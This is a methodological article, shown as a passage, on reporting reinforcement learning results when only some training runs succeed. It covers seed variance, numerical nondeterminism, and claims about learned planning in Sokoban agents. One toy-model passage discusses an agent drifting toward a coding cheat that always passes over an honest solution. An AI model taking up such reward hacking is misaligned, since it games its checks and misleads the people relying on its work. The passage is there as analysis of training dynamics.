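# Reporting reinforcement learning results when only some training runs succeed

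## Why identical training setups produce different agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the agent earns more reward per episode.

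Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt and the text written so far are the state, the model is the policy, and each new piece of text (a token) is an action. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour generates the training data, whereas most other machine learning uses a fixed set of examples. The agent acts under its current policy, the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more likely, and the updated policy collects the next batch of experience. Two agents that behave slightly differently in the first batch therefore learn from different data in the second.

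A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and a checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one point in a run. Computers produce "random" numbers by computing a long sequence from a starting number, called the seed. Researchers who repeat a run usually keep the code and settings the same and change only the seed. The resulting models can differ a great deal, so someone who has trained only one cannot tell whether its behaviour is typical of the procedure.

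### Sources of randomness

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the sources by experiment. They used deep Q-learning, an algorithm that trains a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, on the Atari game Breakout. Five things can vary between two runs of it:

- The initial weights. A new network starts from random numbers.
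- Exploration. Early in training the agent picks all its actions at random, to find out what they do, and it keeps a smaller share of random actions later.
- The environment. In one version of the Atari games, the previous action repeats with a probability of 25%, whatever the agent has just chosen.
- The order of the data. The algorithm stores about a million past steps and learns from small random samples of them.
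- Parallel hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a calculation into many pieces, and rounding errors depend on how they put the pieces together.

The researchers first controlled all five sources, and five runs gave identical learning curves. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the five final scores as a percentage of their mean.

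| Source left free | Mean final score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0% |
| Data order | 132.8 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 17% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the ranking deserves little weight. Nagarajan and colleagues could not statistically separate the effect of initial weights from that of exploration, and the environment group played a harder version of the game. The GPU row is the most instructive. Its five agents had the same starting weights, exploratory actions and game, and their experiences were identical for tens of thousands of steps. Then a rounding difference changed an action, the agents saw different screens, and their behavior diverged further, which the researchers call a cascading effect.

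The sources of variation are slightly different in reinforcement learning of language models. Training normally starts from an existing model, so every run has the same initial weights, and exploration consists of the responses the model samples. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate items on a computer screen, is unusually exact about what its seed controlled. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts went into training, their order, and the random draws behind each response, while the starting checkpoint was byte-identical across runs.

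### Why a fixed seed may not reproduce a run

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not the rest of the computation. Even fixing the random numbers helps only if the program draws them in the same order each time, as Parr (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Reproducibility*. A second implementation of the same algorithm will rarely draw them in the same order as the first.

Rounding is the harder problem. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

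In the same article, Thinking Machines gave a language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the number of requests the server handles together, which varies with load, changes the order in which it adds numbers. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

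Numerical differences during training feed back into the weights. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) studied the usual setup for language models, in which one program generates the responses and another computes the updates. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Two executions of a single program with the same configuration differed 95–97% as much as the two programs did. Changing one input number by a single rounding unit produced 69–91% of that difference on the tokens that followed. For the median token, the mismatch between the two programs was 65–96% as large as the change from one training update.

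Zhu and colleagues also trained a model for 300 updates with the ordinary programs. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition test peaked near update 220 and then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, while a run in which both programs did identical arithmetic kept improving. One run per condition is weak evidence, but Thinking Machines also saw reward collapse in an uncorrected run and training go smoothly once the arithmetic matched.

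The same model, prompt and software can also give different outputs on different types of GPU because the software uses a different multiplication routine for each type, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their fully controlled program on two machines and got two different learning curves, each of which repeated exactly on its own machine. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) reports that every main training run used base seed 42 but the GPU routines were free to vary, so a new run on another system may not end with the same weights.

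Training runs can be repeated exactly. Zhu and colleagues found that earlier methods for making the two programs' outputs match could reduce training speed by up to 91%, while their own system causes almost no slowdown. Repeating a run exactly helps a researcher find a bug or check a reported number, but it doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

### How early luck grows

Training often pushes runs towards different policies, which makes small differences between them matter more. In 2026, the research group Geodesic illustrated why with a toy model small enough to work through by hand.

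Suppose an agent has three actions. A and B each earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The agent keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function: the probability of an action is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three actions. Scores of 0, 0 and 1.1 give A and B a probability of 20% each and C 60%. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm changes every score as follows:

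change in score = step size × share of attempts that used the action × (reward of the action − average reward of the batch)

This example uses batches of five attempts and a step size of 5, which is large so that the effect shows quickly. In the first batch, the agent happens to try A twice, C three times and B never. The average reward is 0.4. A's score rises by 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2, C's score falls by 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2, and B's score does not change. A now has a probability of 64%. With the new probabilities, a typical second batch has three attempts at A and one each at B and C. The average reward is 0.8, so A gains another 0.6 and B gains only 0.2, although both earned the same reward per attempt.

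| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After batch 1 (A twice, C three times) | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| After batch 2 (A three times, B once, C once) | 79% | 16% | 5% |

The agent is now less likely to choose B, even though B is exactly as good as A. The first batch was equally likely to contain B twice and A never, which would have had the opposite effect. Both agents soon earn nearly full reward, so a chart of reward over time would not distinguish them.

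With an unlimited number of attempts per batch, sampling would add no randomness, so A and B would stay equally likely if they started that way. If one started ahead, its lead would still grow. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for the idealised case of continuous training. The probability of any action with less than the highest reward falls to zero, and between two equally good actions, the ratio of the more likely to the less likely keeps increasing. When A is ahead, the logarithm of this ratio grows at a rate of (probability of A − probability of B) × (1 − average reward), so the lead drives its own growth. Sampling matters because it creates a lead where none existed. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from one symmetrical starting point scattered towards both A and B, but less so with larger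 batches and smaller steps.

A behaviour that is more likely at the start can grow faster for a time than one that earns more reward. Geodesic gives the example of an honest way to solve coding tasks that works 80% of the time and a cheat that always works. If the agent begins with a probability of 30% for the honest way, 5% for the cheat and 65% for plain failure, the average reward is 0.29. The expected push towards the honest way is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.29), or about 0.15, against 0.05 × (1 − 0.29), or about 0.04, for the cheat, so the honest way grows faster at first. In this model, long enough training eventually favours the cheat, so the resulting agent also depends on when the run stops. With small batches, a few early samples of the cheat can make the agent switch to it sooner in some runs.

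By the same formula, an agent that never receives a reward learns nothing. If all five attempts land on C, every reward equals the average, so every change is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) encountered this problem with a language model that could not solve a graph-search puzzle. Neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor three more elaborate methods helped, but the model began to learn when easier puzzles were mixed into the training set.

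When rewards are rare, chance can determine whether a run learns anything. Suppose an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times and the algorithm makes 100 updates with eight attempts each. The chance that all 800 attempts fail is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. Nearly half of the runs would end where they began, while the others would have at least one success to reinforce, so the same training setup would produce two separate clusters of agents.

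Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, counted how often an agent settles on the worse of two options, where one always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share that ended on the worse option rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Their algorithm subtracted a fixed baseline of −1 from each reward, so even a reward of 0 counted as +1 and the agent became more likely to repeat whatever it tried. They call such updates committal. With other baselines, they proved that the agent finds the better option, so the danger depends on the algorithm. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that plain softmax policy gradient, the family that includes the three-action example, cannot keep choosing a worse action forever, whereas some faster methods can. But the proof assumes unlimited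 training, so a real run can still end on a worse action.

Geodesic states that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. *G²RPO*, a 2026 paper, offers some support for the idea in large models. It analyzes GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and is closely related to the update rule above. According to this analysis, GRPO makes correct solution strategies compete until one dominates. This leaves open whether different runs of a large model settle on different strategies, which can only be answered by training several times.

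Some evidence also suggests that a run's starting conditions do not determine whether it succeeds. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained simulated robots from camera images with 40 seeds per task. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those never did. To test whether the starting conditions were the cause, the researchers drew ten combinations of initial weights and first experiences and launched two runs from each. If some starts were better than others, the two runs in a pair should have performed similarly, but the correlation between them was close to zero.

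The failed runs shared a numerical fault. The network's outputs had grown so large that the robot's actions were stuck at their upper or lower limits, where small changes to the weights had no effect. All runs seemed to begin with this fault, but most recovered. Limiting the size of the network's internal signals, together with other changes, cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value.

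This finding is compatible with the large effect of initial weights in Breakout. Varying the weights alone is enough to make runs turn out differently, and so is varying almost anything else. The weights need not decide which run fails, because later chance events can overturn any advantage they gave. The result also shows that engineers can change the share of failed runs. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the algorithm when training was disturbed on purpose. One brief jump in the step size permanently ruined a run of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, while SAC and TD3, two alternatives, carried on.

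### The split-group experiments of 2017

Researchers took notice of the problem in 2017, when papers commonly compared algorithms by averaging five runs or fewer. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested whether such an average could mislead. They trained TRPO, a leading algorithm of the day, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds. They divided the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves were well apart, and a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A reader shown the two curves labelled as different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

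*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) brought the experiment to a wide audience. It has the same statistics, to the last decimal, as the paper by Islam and colleagues and shares several of its authors, so the two papers probably describe the same ten runs and should count as one demonstration. Islam and colleagues also tested a second robot, Hopper, and found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.18).

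Both groups of runs came from the same procedure, so there was no real difference for the test to detect. A valid test would then give a p-value of 0.0016 or lower about once in 600 tries, so either the researchers got an unusual split or the test is poorly suited to learning curves. Either way, five runs per algorithm and a conventional test could produce a confident but false conclusion. Researchers were also tempted to pick favorable runs. Islam and colleagues noted that some public code included a search for the best seed, and Henderson and colleagues noted that papers sometimes reported only the best few of several runs. Later studies used many more runs, including one with 100 runs of PPO and SAC.

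### Three ways in which runs differ

Some runs fail outright. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which players steer a peg with a magnet, five agents learned from scratch with a reward only for goals. Two of them ended 56% and 49% of their episodes by steering the peg into their own goal, while the other three ended between 18% and 29% that way. The average of 34% falls between these two groups, so it doesn't represent any of the five agents.

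In other cases every run learns the task, but to a different degree. How much the runs vary depends on the training method as well as the task. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers three language models and five training methods, with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of a score for agreement with Democratic Party positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across combinations of model and method.

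Runs that succeed equally can also behave differently. *QLPO* (2026) reports a mild case in which three GRPO runs of one model reached almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below 1% of the mean, but the length of their answers varied by 12%. That difference is visible in the answers, but a difference that appears only in situations training did not cover is harder to notice. In Geodesic's model, two motives can lead to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Both earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot favour either one and, as with A and B above, the one with the early lead grows.

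A training score can miss large differences in behaviour outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model that they taught to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label, and its scores on the A questions did not reveal the drop. The experiment does not measure how often runs diverge, because the researchers planted both characters deliberately and all five seeds gave the same result. Ordinary training can also produce this divergence. Maze agents trained by the same procedure may follow either the colour or the shape of their goal, depending on the seed, and only a maze that separates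 the two reveals which.

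## Say whether the claim concerns one agent, some runs or every run

If a researcher trains one maze agent and sees it follow the colour of its goal, the result supports "this agent follows colour" but not "agents trained this way follow colour", since another seed may produce an agent that follows the goal's shape.

In research on learned planners, a claim about one agent can differ greatly from a claim about some runs or every run. A learned planner is a neural network that has learned in training to work out a sequence of future moves before it acts. Showing that a network does this takes a detailed study of its internal signals, so researchers often examine only one or two networks.

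### Four claims from one experiment

Suppose a researcher trains a network on puzzles and finds convincing evidence that it plans. The researcher could then make any of four claims:

- A checkpoint claim concerns one saved model: this network plans.
- An existence claim concerns what the procedure can do: training of this kind can produce a network that plans.
- A frequency claim concerns a share of runs: about three quarters of runs produce a network that plans.
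- A universal claim concerns every run, or all but a stated small share: training of this kind always produces a network that plans.

One planning network is enough to support the checkpoint claim and the existence claim, but it is weak evidence about frequency. If only 5% of runs produced planners, about one in 20 researchers who each trained a single network would find one. A single network that does not plan does not disprove the existence claim, because the next run might produce a planner.

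One exception refutes the claim that every run has the property, but a few runs without an exception are only weak evidence for it. If 80% of runs produced planners, five out of five would do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). No number of runs can prove that every run has the property. The claim that at least 95% of runs have it is more useful in practice, because a large enough sample can support it.

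### Notation for success and for the property

A run can fail at its task, and it can lack the property under study. These are separate questions. Let S stand for a successful run, by whatever criterion the researcher has chosen, and T for a run whose final model has the property. In an invented example, a researcher trains 20 networks and tests all of them for planning:

| | Plans | Does not plan | Total |
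|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Failed runs | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| All runs | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Four shares describe these runs:

- P(S) is the run success rate, 12/20 = 60%.
- P(T given S) is the share of successful runs with the property, 9/12 = 75%.
- P(T and S) is the share of all runs that succeed and have the property, 9/20 = 45%. It equals P(S) × P(T given S).
- P(T) is the share of all runs with the property, 10/20 = 50%.

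The shares in a sample only estimate the probabilities, and with 20 runs the estimates are rough. But the exact probabilities would also differ from one another, so "75% of the networks plan" and "half of the networks plan" could both describe this experiment. The 75% is a success-conditional result, which counts only the successful runs, and the 50% is an unconditional result, which counts every run started.

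When a researcher tests only the successful runs for the property, the results give a range for P(T) rather than an exact value. In the example, the nine planners among the successful runs are 45% of all runs, and the eight untested failures are another 40%, so P(T) is between 45% and 85%.

The same reasoning applies to any quantity X that a researcher can measure in each run, such as the episode success rate of the final model. With n runs, of which m succeed, the average is the sum of X over the successful runs plus the sum over the failed runs, divided by n. The first sum equals m times the average among successful runs, and the second equals (n − m) times the average among failures. This gives

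average of X = (m/n) × (average among successes) + (1 − m/n) × (average among failures).

As the number of runs grows, m/n approaches P(S) and the averages approach expected values, written E:

E[X] = P(S) E[X given S] + (1 − P(S)) E[X given failure].

Suppose the probability that a run succeeds, P(S), is 60%. If successful networks solve 90% of puzzles and failed ones solve 5%, the average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%, which describes none of the networks. The same formula gives P(T), the probability that a run has property T, if X is 1 for a run with the property and 0 for a run without it. If 75% of successful runs and 12.5% of failed runs have the property, P(T) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

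The formula also shows that a new training method can raise the average by making more runs succeed, by improving the successful runs or by making the failures less bad. If a researcher reports only E[X], the reader can't tell which of these happened.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Measurements of the one model, and none of the probabilities |
| Existence | P(T) above zero, which one run with the property establishes |
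| Frequency | An estimate of P(T), P(T given S) or P(T and S), with the number of runs behind it |
| Universal | P(T) equal to 1, or at least as high as a stated level |

The right share for a frequency claim depends on the claim's purpose. P(T and S) is the chance that a new run succeeds and produces an agent that plans. Someone who will discard failed runs and keep training until one succeeds needs P(T given S), the chance that a successful run produces an agent that plans, though selecting successful runs can bias comparisons between methods. A universal claim that covers only successful runs should state that condition, as in "every successful run plans".

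### Planning built into the network

Some networks have a planning method in their structure, and training only has to fill in the details. The best-known example builds on value iteration, a standard algorithm that gives every square of a map a value: the reward an agent can collect from there. Each pass updates all the squares:

new value of a square = the highest, over all actions, of (reward for the action + γ × expected old value of the square it leads to).

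The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose that stepping onto the goal ends the episode with a reward of 1, all other moves earn 0, every value starts at 0, and γ is 0.9. After one pass, the squares beside the goal have a value of 1. After two passes, the squares two steps away have 0.9, and after three passes those three steps away have 0.81. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total will follow a shortest path.

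In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) observed that such a pass has the same form as a layer of a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position of an image. In a value iteration network (VIN), the layer computes one total per action for each square and keeps the highest, and the network repeats this a fixed number of times. The designers supply this structure, and the network learns from data which squares are rewarding and where each action leads.

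A planning structure does not guarantee that training will find good weights for it. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, reported that the final performance of VINs often depended on the seed. They replaced the step that keeps the highest total with an LSTM, a standard component that learns how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. They trained each version three times per setting on 100,000 small mazes. The table shows results on new mazes where the agent can move in four directions. Each figure is the percentage of starting positions from which the network found a shortest path, with the standard deviation across the three runs in brackets.

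| Passes | VIN | Gated network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.1 (1.5) | 95.2 (below 0.1) |
| 10 | 92.7 (1.4) | 99.0 (below 0.1) |
| 15 | 94.2 (0.6) | 99.6 (below 0.1) |
| 20 | 94.3 (0.8) | 99.7 (0.1) |

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but the gated network varied less in every row. The variation cannot come from sampled episodes, because Lee and colleagues trained on all positions of each maze instead of letting an agent wander through it.

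None of these runs failed outright. With three runs, a mean of 90.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the worst run cannot have scored much below 88%. If success means finding the shortest path from at least 80% of positions, P(S) is 3 out of 3 in every cell, and the whole improvement comes from E[X given S]. If the threshold is 95% instead, you can't tell from the mean and standard deviation in the table how many of the VIN runs succeeded.

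Lee and colleagues also varied the settings of the two networks. With 30 passes and the two largest grids of weights, VIN training diverged on mazes where the agent has to turn before it can change direction. A claim about how often training succeeds needs a sample of runs with the same settings, so these failures do not belong in a success rate for runs with other settings.

### Deep thinking networks before and after a stability constraint

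In deep thinking networks, by contrast, the share of successful runs changed greatly. A deep thinking network repeatedly applies the same block of layers to a working memory. Researchers train it on small puzzles with a few repetitions, then test it on larger puzzles with more repetitions. A network that has learned a general method should solve these too. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the training puzzles come with solutions, but the question of how many runs succeed is the same.

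Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, studied why many of these networks break down on larger puzzles and found that the layers in the repeated block could typically enlarge the numbers passing through them. If each repetition multiplied the scratchpad by 1.1, it would grow 17-fold over 30 repetitions, which a network may tolerate, but about 5 × 10²⁰-fold over 500. A network can therefore pass every test at the training size and still fail on a puzzle that needs more steps.

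Their remedy is a Lipschitz constraint, a limit on how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. For any two scratchpads v and w, the repeated block c must satisfy

distance between c(v) and c(w) ≤ K × distance between v and w, with K below 1.

Every repetition then brings different scratchpads closer together, and a classical theorem guarantees that the process settles on a single result. The researchers kept K close to 1 because a network that settles too quickly does so before information can travel across a large puzzle.

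The old and new designs were compared on a task where the network must track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. Thirty networks of each design were trained on strings of 32 bits and tested on 10,000 strings of 512 bits. An answer counted as correct only if every bit was right.

| Design | Runs above 90% accuracy on 512 bits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 2 of 30 | 7% |
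| With the Lipschitz constraint and other changes | 28 of 30 | 93% |

These counts support a claim about how often each design succeeds. They also refute the claim that every run of the new design succeeds, because two runs missed the threshold. The earlier design's two successes show that it can extrapolate. If the researchers had trained 30 networks of each design and reported only the best of each, both designs would have passed the test, and readers would have missed the main difference between them.

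The table gives the probability that a run extrapolates to 512 bits. It does not separate the probability of learning the 32-bit task from the probability of extrapolating once that task is learned. With the earlier design, some small networks never learned the 32-bit task, and many that learned it extrapolated poorly. An engineer would want to know which problem caused more of the failures, since the remedies may differ.

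The constraint is not the only reason for the improvement. The new design also normalises signals outside the repeated block, adds bias terms and uses a different activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input). In a smaller comparison with five networks per version, the new activation function seemed to help the earlier design too. But Bear and colleagues report that, without the constraint, the additional changes often made networks fail completely. The comparison also used networks with 32 channels, a size the researchers chose to emphasise the new design's performance in small networks. The published version of the earlier design had 400 channels.

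The success rate also depends on the task. The researchers trained 14 networks of each design on 17 × 17 mazes and tested them on 33 × 33 mazes. When they trained the new design on the 9 × 9 mazes used in earlier work, the networks often learned trivial solutions that did not extrapolate. On chess puzzles, the two designs performed about equally. It is therefore accurate to say that 28 of 30 small networks extrapolated on the bit-string task, but too broad to say that the new design makes training reliable.

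In their experiments on the travelling salesperson problem, the task of finding a short route through a set of cities, a numerical routine very occasionally failed during training, and the researchers then stopped the run and started again. Restarting is reasonable if the aim is to obtain a working network, but an unconditional run success rate has to include the stopped runs in its denominator.

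### The Sokoban agents

The most detailed evidence of planning learned through reinforcement learning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called DRC on this game. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. One version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before every move. The training was model-free, meaning the designers gave the agent no simulator of the game and no search procedure.

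DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, compared with 56% for a VIN. The DRC learning curve behind this comparison averages five independent runs with fixed settings, while the VIN curve averages the five best runs from a search over 102 combinations of settings. This selection favoured the VIN, so it cannot explain the DRC's lead, but it also means that the VIN figure is not an estimate of what an ordinary run would achieve.

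A high score does not prove that an agent plans, so Guez and colleagues looked for behaviour they would expect from a planner, including better results with more time to compute. They made trained agents stand still at the start of a level, which gave the network extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board. Across five networks, this raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by about 5%. A simpler network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

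#### Evidence from inside the networks

Later studies looked for the plan in the agent's internal signals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a specific fact from those signals. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions also improved over the extra rounds of computation, which suggests that the agent refines its plan during those rounds.

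A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's memory directly. They built levels with a short and a long route and made the memory represent the long route as the plan. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

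All of these results come from one trained agent. The five seeds in the paper are for the probes, so they show that the measurement is stable but not whether other agents would give the same results. The researchers also examined checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million training steps, and found that the plan representation appeared together with the benefit from thinking time. These checkpoints trace how planning developed in one run. The paper's appendices add evidence from variants of DRC, a different type of network and another game. Each of these is a different procedure, so they extend the existence claim but don't show how often any one procedure produces an agent that plans.

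In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained five DRC(3,3) networks and picked one for detailed analysis. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they used the probe to intervene, they redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted any of the three alternative directions as a success and excluded moves that would obviously ruin the level. Six extra thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%.

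One finding in the same paper rests on more networks. The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, and the researchers suspected that it did so to gain time for planning. They trained new agents that could also stand still, using four different penalties for doing so and three seeds for each penalty. When the penalty was smaller, agents stood still more and walked in fewer circles. Claims in one paper can thus rest on quite different numbers of runs, so a single sentence about "the number of seeds" would be wrong for some of them.

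#### What replicated in four other networks

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and traced how the agent constructs its plan. They used the same network as the 2024 study, so the two papers provide evidence about only one agent.

The network's memory holds 96 numbers for each square, one per channel. The researchers found that 59 of these channels are path channels, which mark where a box or the agent will move. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers made the agent take a different action of their choice in 88.1% of cases by changing the movement channels.

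Some weights mark the first squares of a path next to boxes and targets, and others, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, extend the plan from both ends, square by square. Walls produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions are active on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker through a winner-takes-all mechanism.

The researchers then checked four other DRC(3,3) networks from independent runs. An automatic method labelled channels that predicted future moves accurately enough. It found 31 box channels and seven agent channels in the original network, and 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels in the others. All five networks had channels for both near and distant moves, and the plan extension kernels also recurred. The winner-takes-all mechanism appeared in "most networks" according to the paper's text but in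 "all" according to a figure caption, so the exact count is unclear.

This is good evidence that the structure recurs, but it has two limitations. The automatic labels only partly matched the researchers' manual labels for the original network, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels (100% would be perfect agreement). And although the four other networks contain the same kind of channels and weights, the researchers tested only the original network to see whether changing the channels changes what the agent does.

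| Evidence | Study | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from extra thinking time | Guez and colleagues | 5 |
| Probes and interventions in simple levels | Bush and colleagues | 1 |
| Probes and interventions in hard levels | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | 1, picked from 5 |
| Standing still instead of circling | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | 3 for each of 4 costs |
| Path channels that drive actions | Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | 1, the same as in 2024 |
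| Presence of path channels and extension kernels | Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | 5, including the original |

The rows cannot simply be added up, because a frequency refers to one training procedure and the two studies used different ones. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a symbolic description of the board and trained it for 250 million steps, while the 2024 study used images and about two billion steps.

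The rows also use different definitions of planning. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that its agent does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. The 2025 paper describes competing paths in the same network and treats the strength of a path as similar to an estimate of its value. Both papers say the network has a plan that influences its actions, but they differ on whether it searches. A researcher has to define T before counting the runs that have it.

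### One headline as four claims

A natural headline for the path-channels result would be "A neural network that learned Sokoban without a planning module stores its plans in path channels that drive its actions." Here, "a neural network" could mean one network or a class of networks. The table lists the possible readings separately.

| Claim | The headline rewritten | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study stores its plans in path channels that drive its actions. | Strong: erasing or changing the channels had the expected effects. |
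| Existence | Training a DRC(3,3) network on Sokoban can produce such a network. | Strong: the same network is sufficient. |
| Frequency | All five networks examined had path channels, and in the one network tested, the channels drove its actions. | Accurate as a count, but the share among future runs remains uncertain. |
| Universal | Every DRC(3,3) network trained this way stores its plans in path channels that drive its actions. | Insufficient: there is no known exception, but only five networks were candidates and only one had the full test. |

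The headline contains two properties, so the frequency claim needs a count for each. All five networks examined have path channels. Only one was tested for whether those channels drive the agent's actions, and in that network they do. "Five of five networks plan in path channels" would wrongly imply that all five were shown to have the second property.

The comparison of the five networks also gives no solve rates, so readers can't tell whether its five-out-of-five result estimates P(T) or P(T given S). The distinction matters little if nearly every DRC(3,3) run learns the game. It would matter for DRC(1,1), a smaller version whose training was much less stable in the 2024 study.

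The papers' conclusions vary in scope. Bush and colleagues write that model-free agents "can learn to plan", which is an existence claim and fits their evidence. The path-channels paper also concludes that mesa-optimizers exist, meaning trained models that pursue goals through an internal search. One network is enough to support that conclusion if the reader accepts that it searches and that its path strengths represent a goal. The same paper calls the mechanism a stable solution that emerges consistently across training runs. Readers can judge this frequency claim only if it appears with the count, which is five networks, all of one architecture and trained on one game.

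## Define success and choose the number of runs before training

A count such as "five of five networks" depends on what counts as success and how many runs the researcher trained. It is best to settle both before training starts. A researcher who has seen the scores can easily pick a threshold that makes the method look reliable, or stop adding runs when the results look good, without intending to mislead anyone.

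### What a success criterion should specify

A complete criterion specifies the metric, the threshold, when in training to measure it, and how to treat runs that do not finish. For a Sokoban agent, it might read: "A run succeeds if its weights after 250 million steps solve at least 80% of 1,000 new levels. If a machine fails, we repeat the run with the same seed. If training diverges, the run counts as a failure."

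Which method wins can depend on the metric. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared four ways of keeping a language model's training stable. COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but GSPO had the highest training reward within 100 steps. COMBO came fourth on that second metric, partly because it never completed the 100 steps.

The training step at which success is measured matters because a run can learn a task and then lose it. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a study of agents that learn a model of their environment, five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. In one run, the smoothed return peaked at +99.0, but the last ten results averaged −31.9. With a threshold of +50, this run would succeed if judged by its best checkpoint but fail if judged by its final one. Either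 rule is acceptable, but picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the result. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) avoided this by choosing checkpoints on one set of maps and testing them on others that no run had used.

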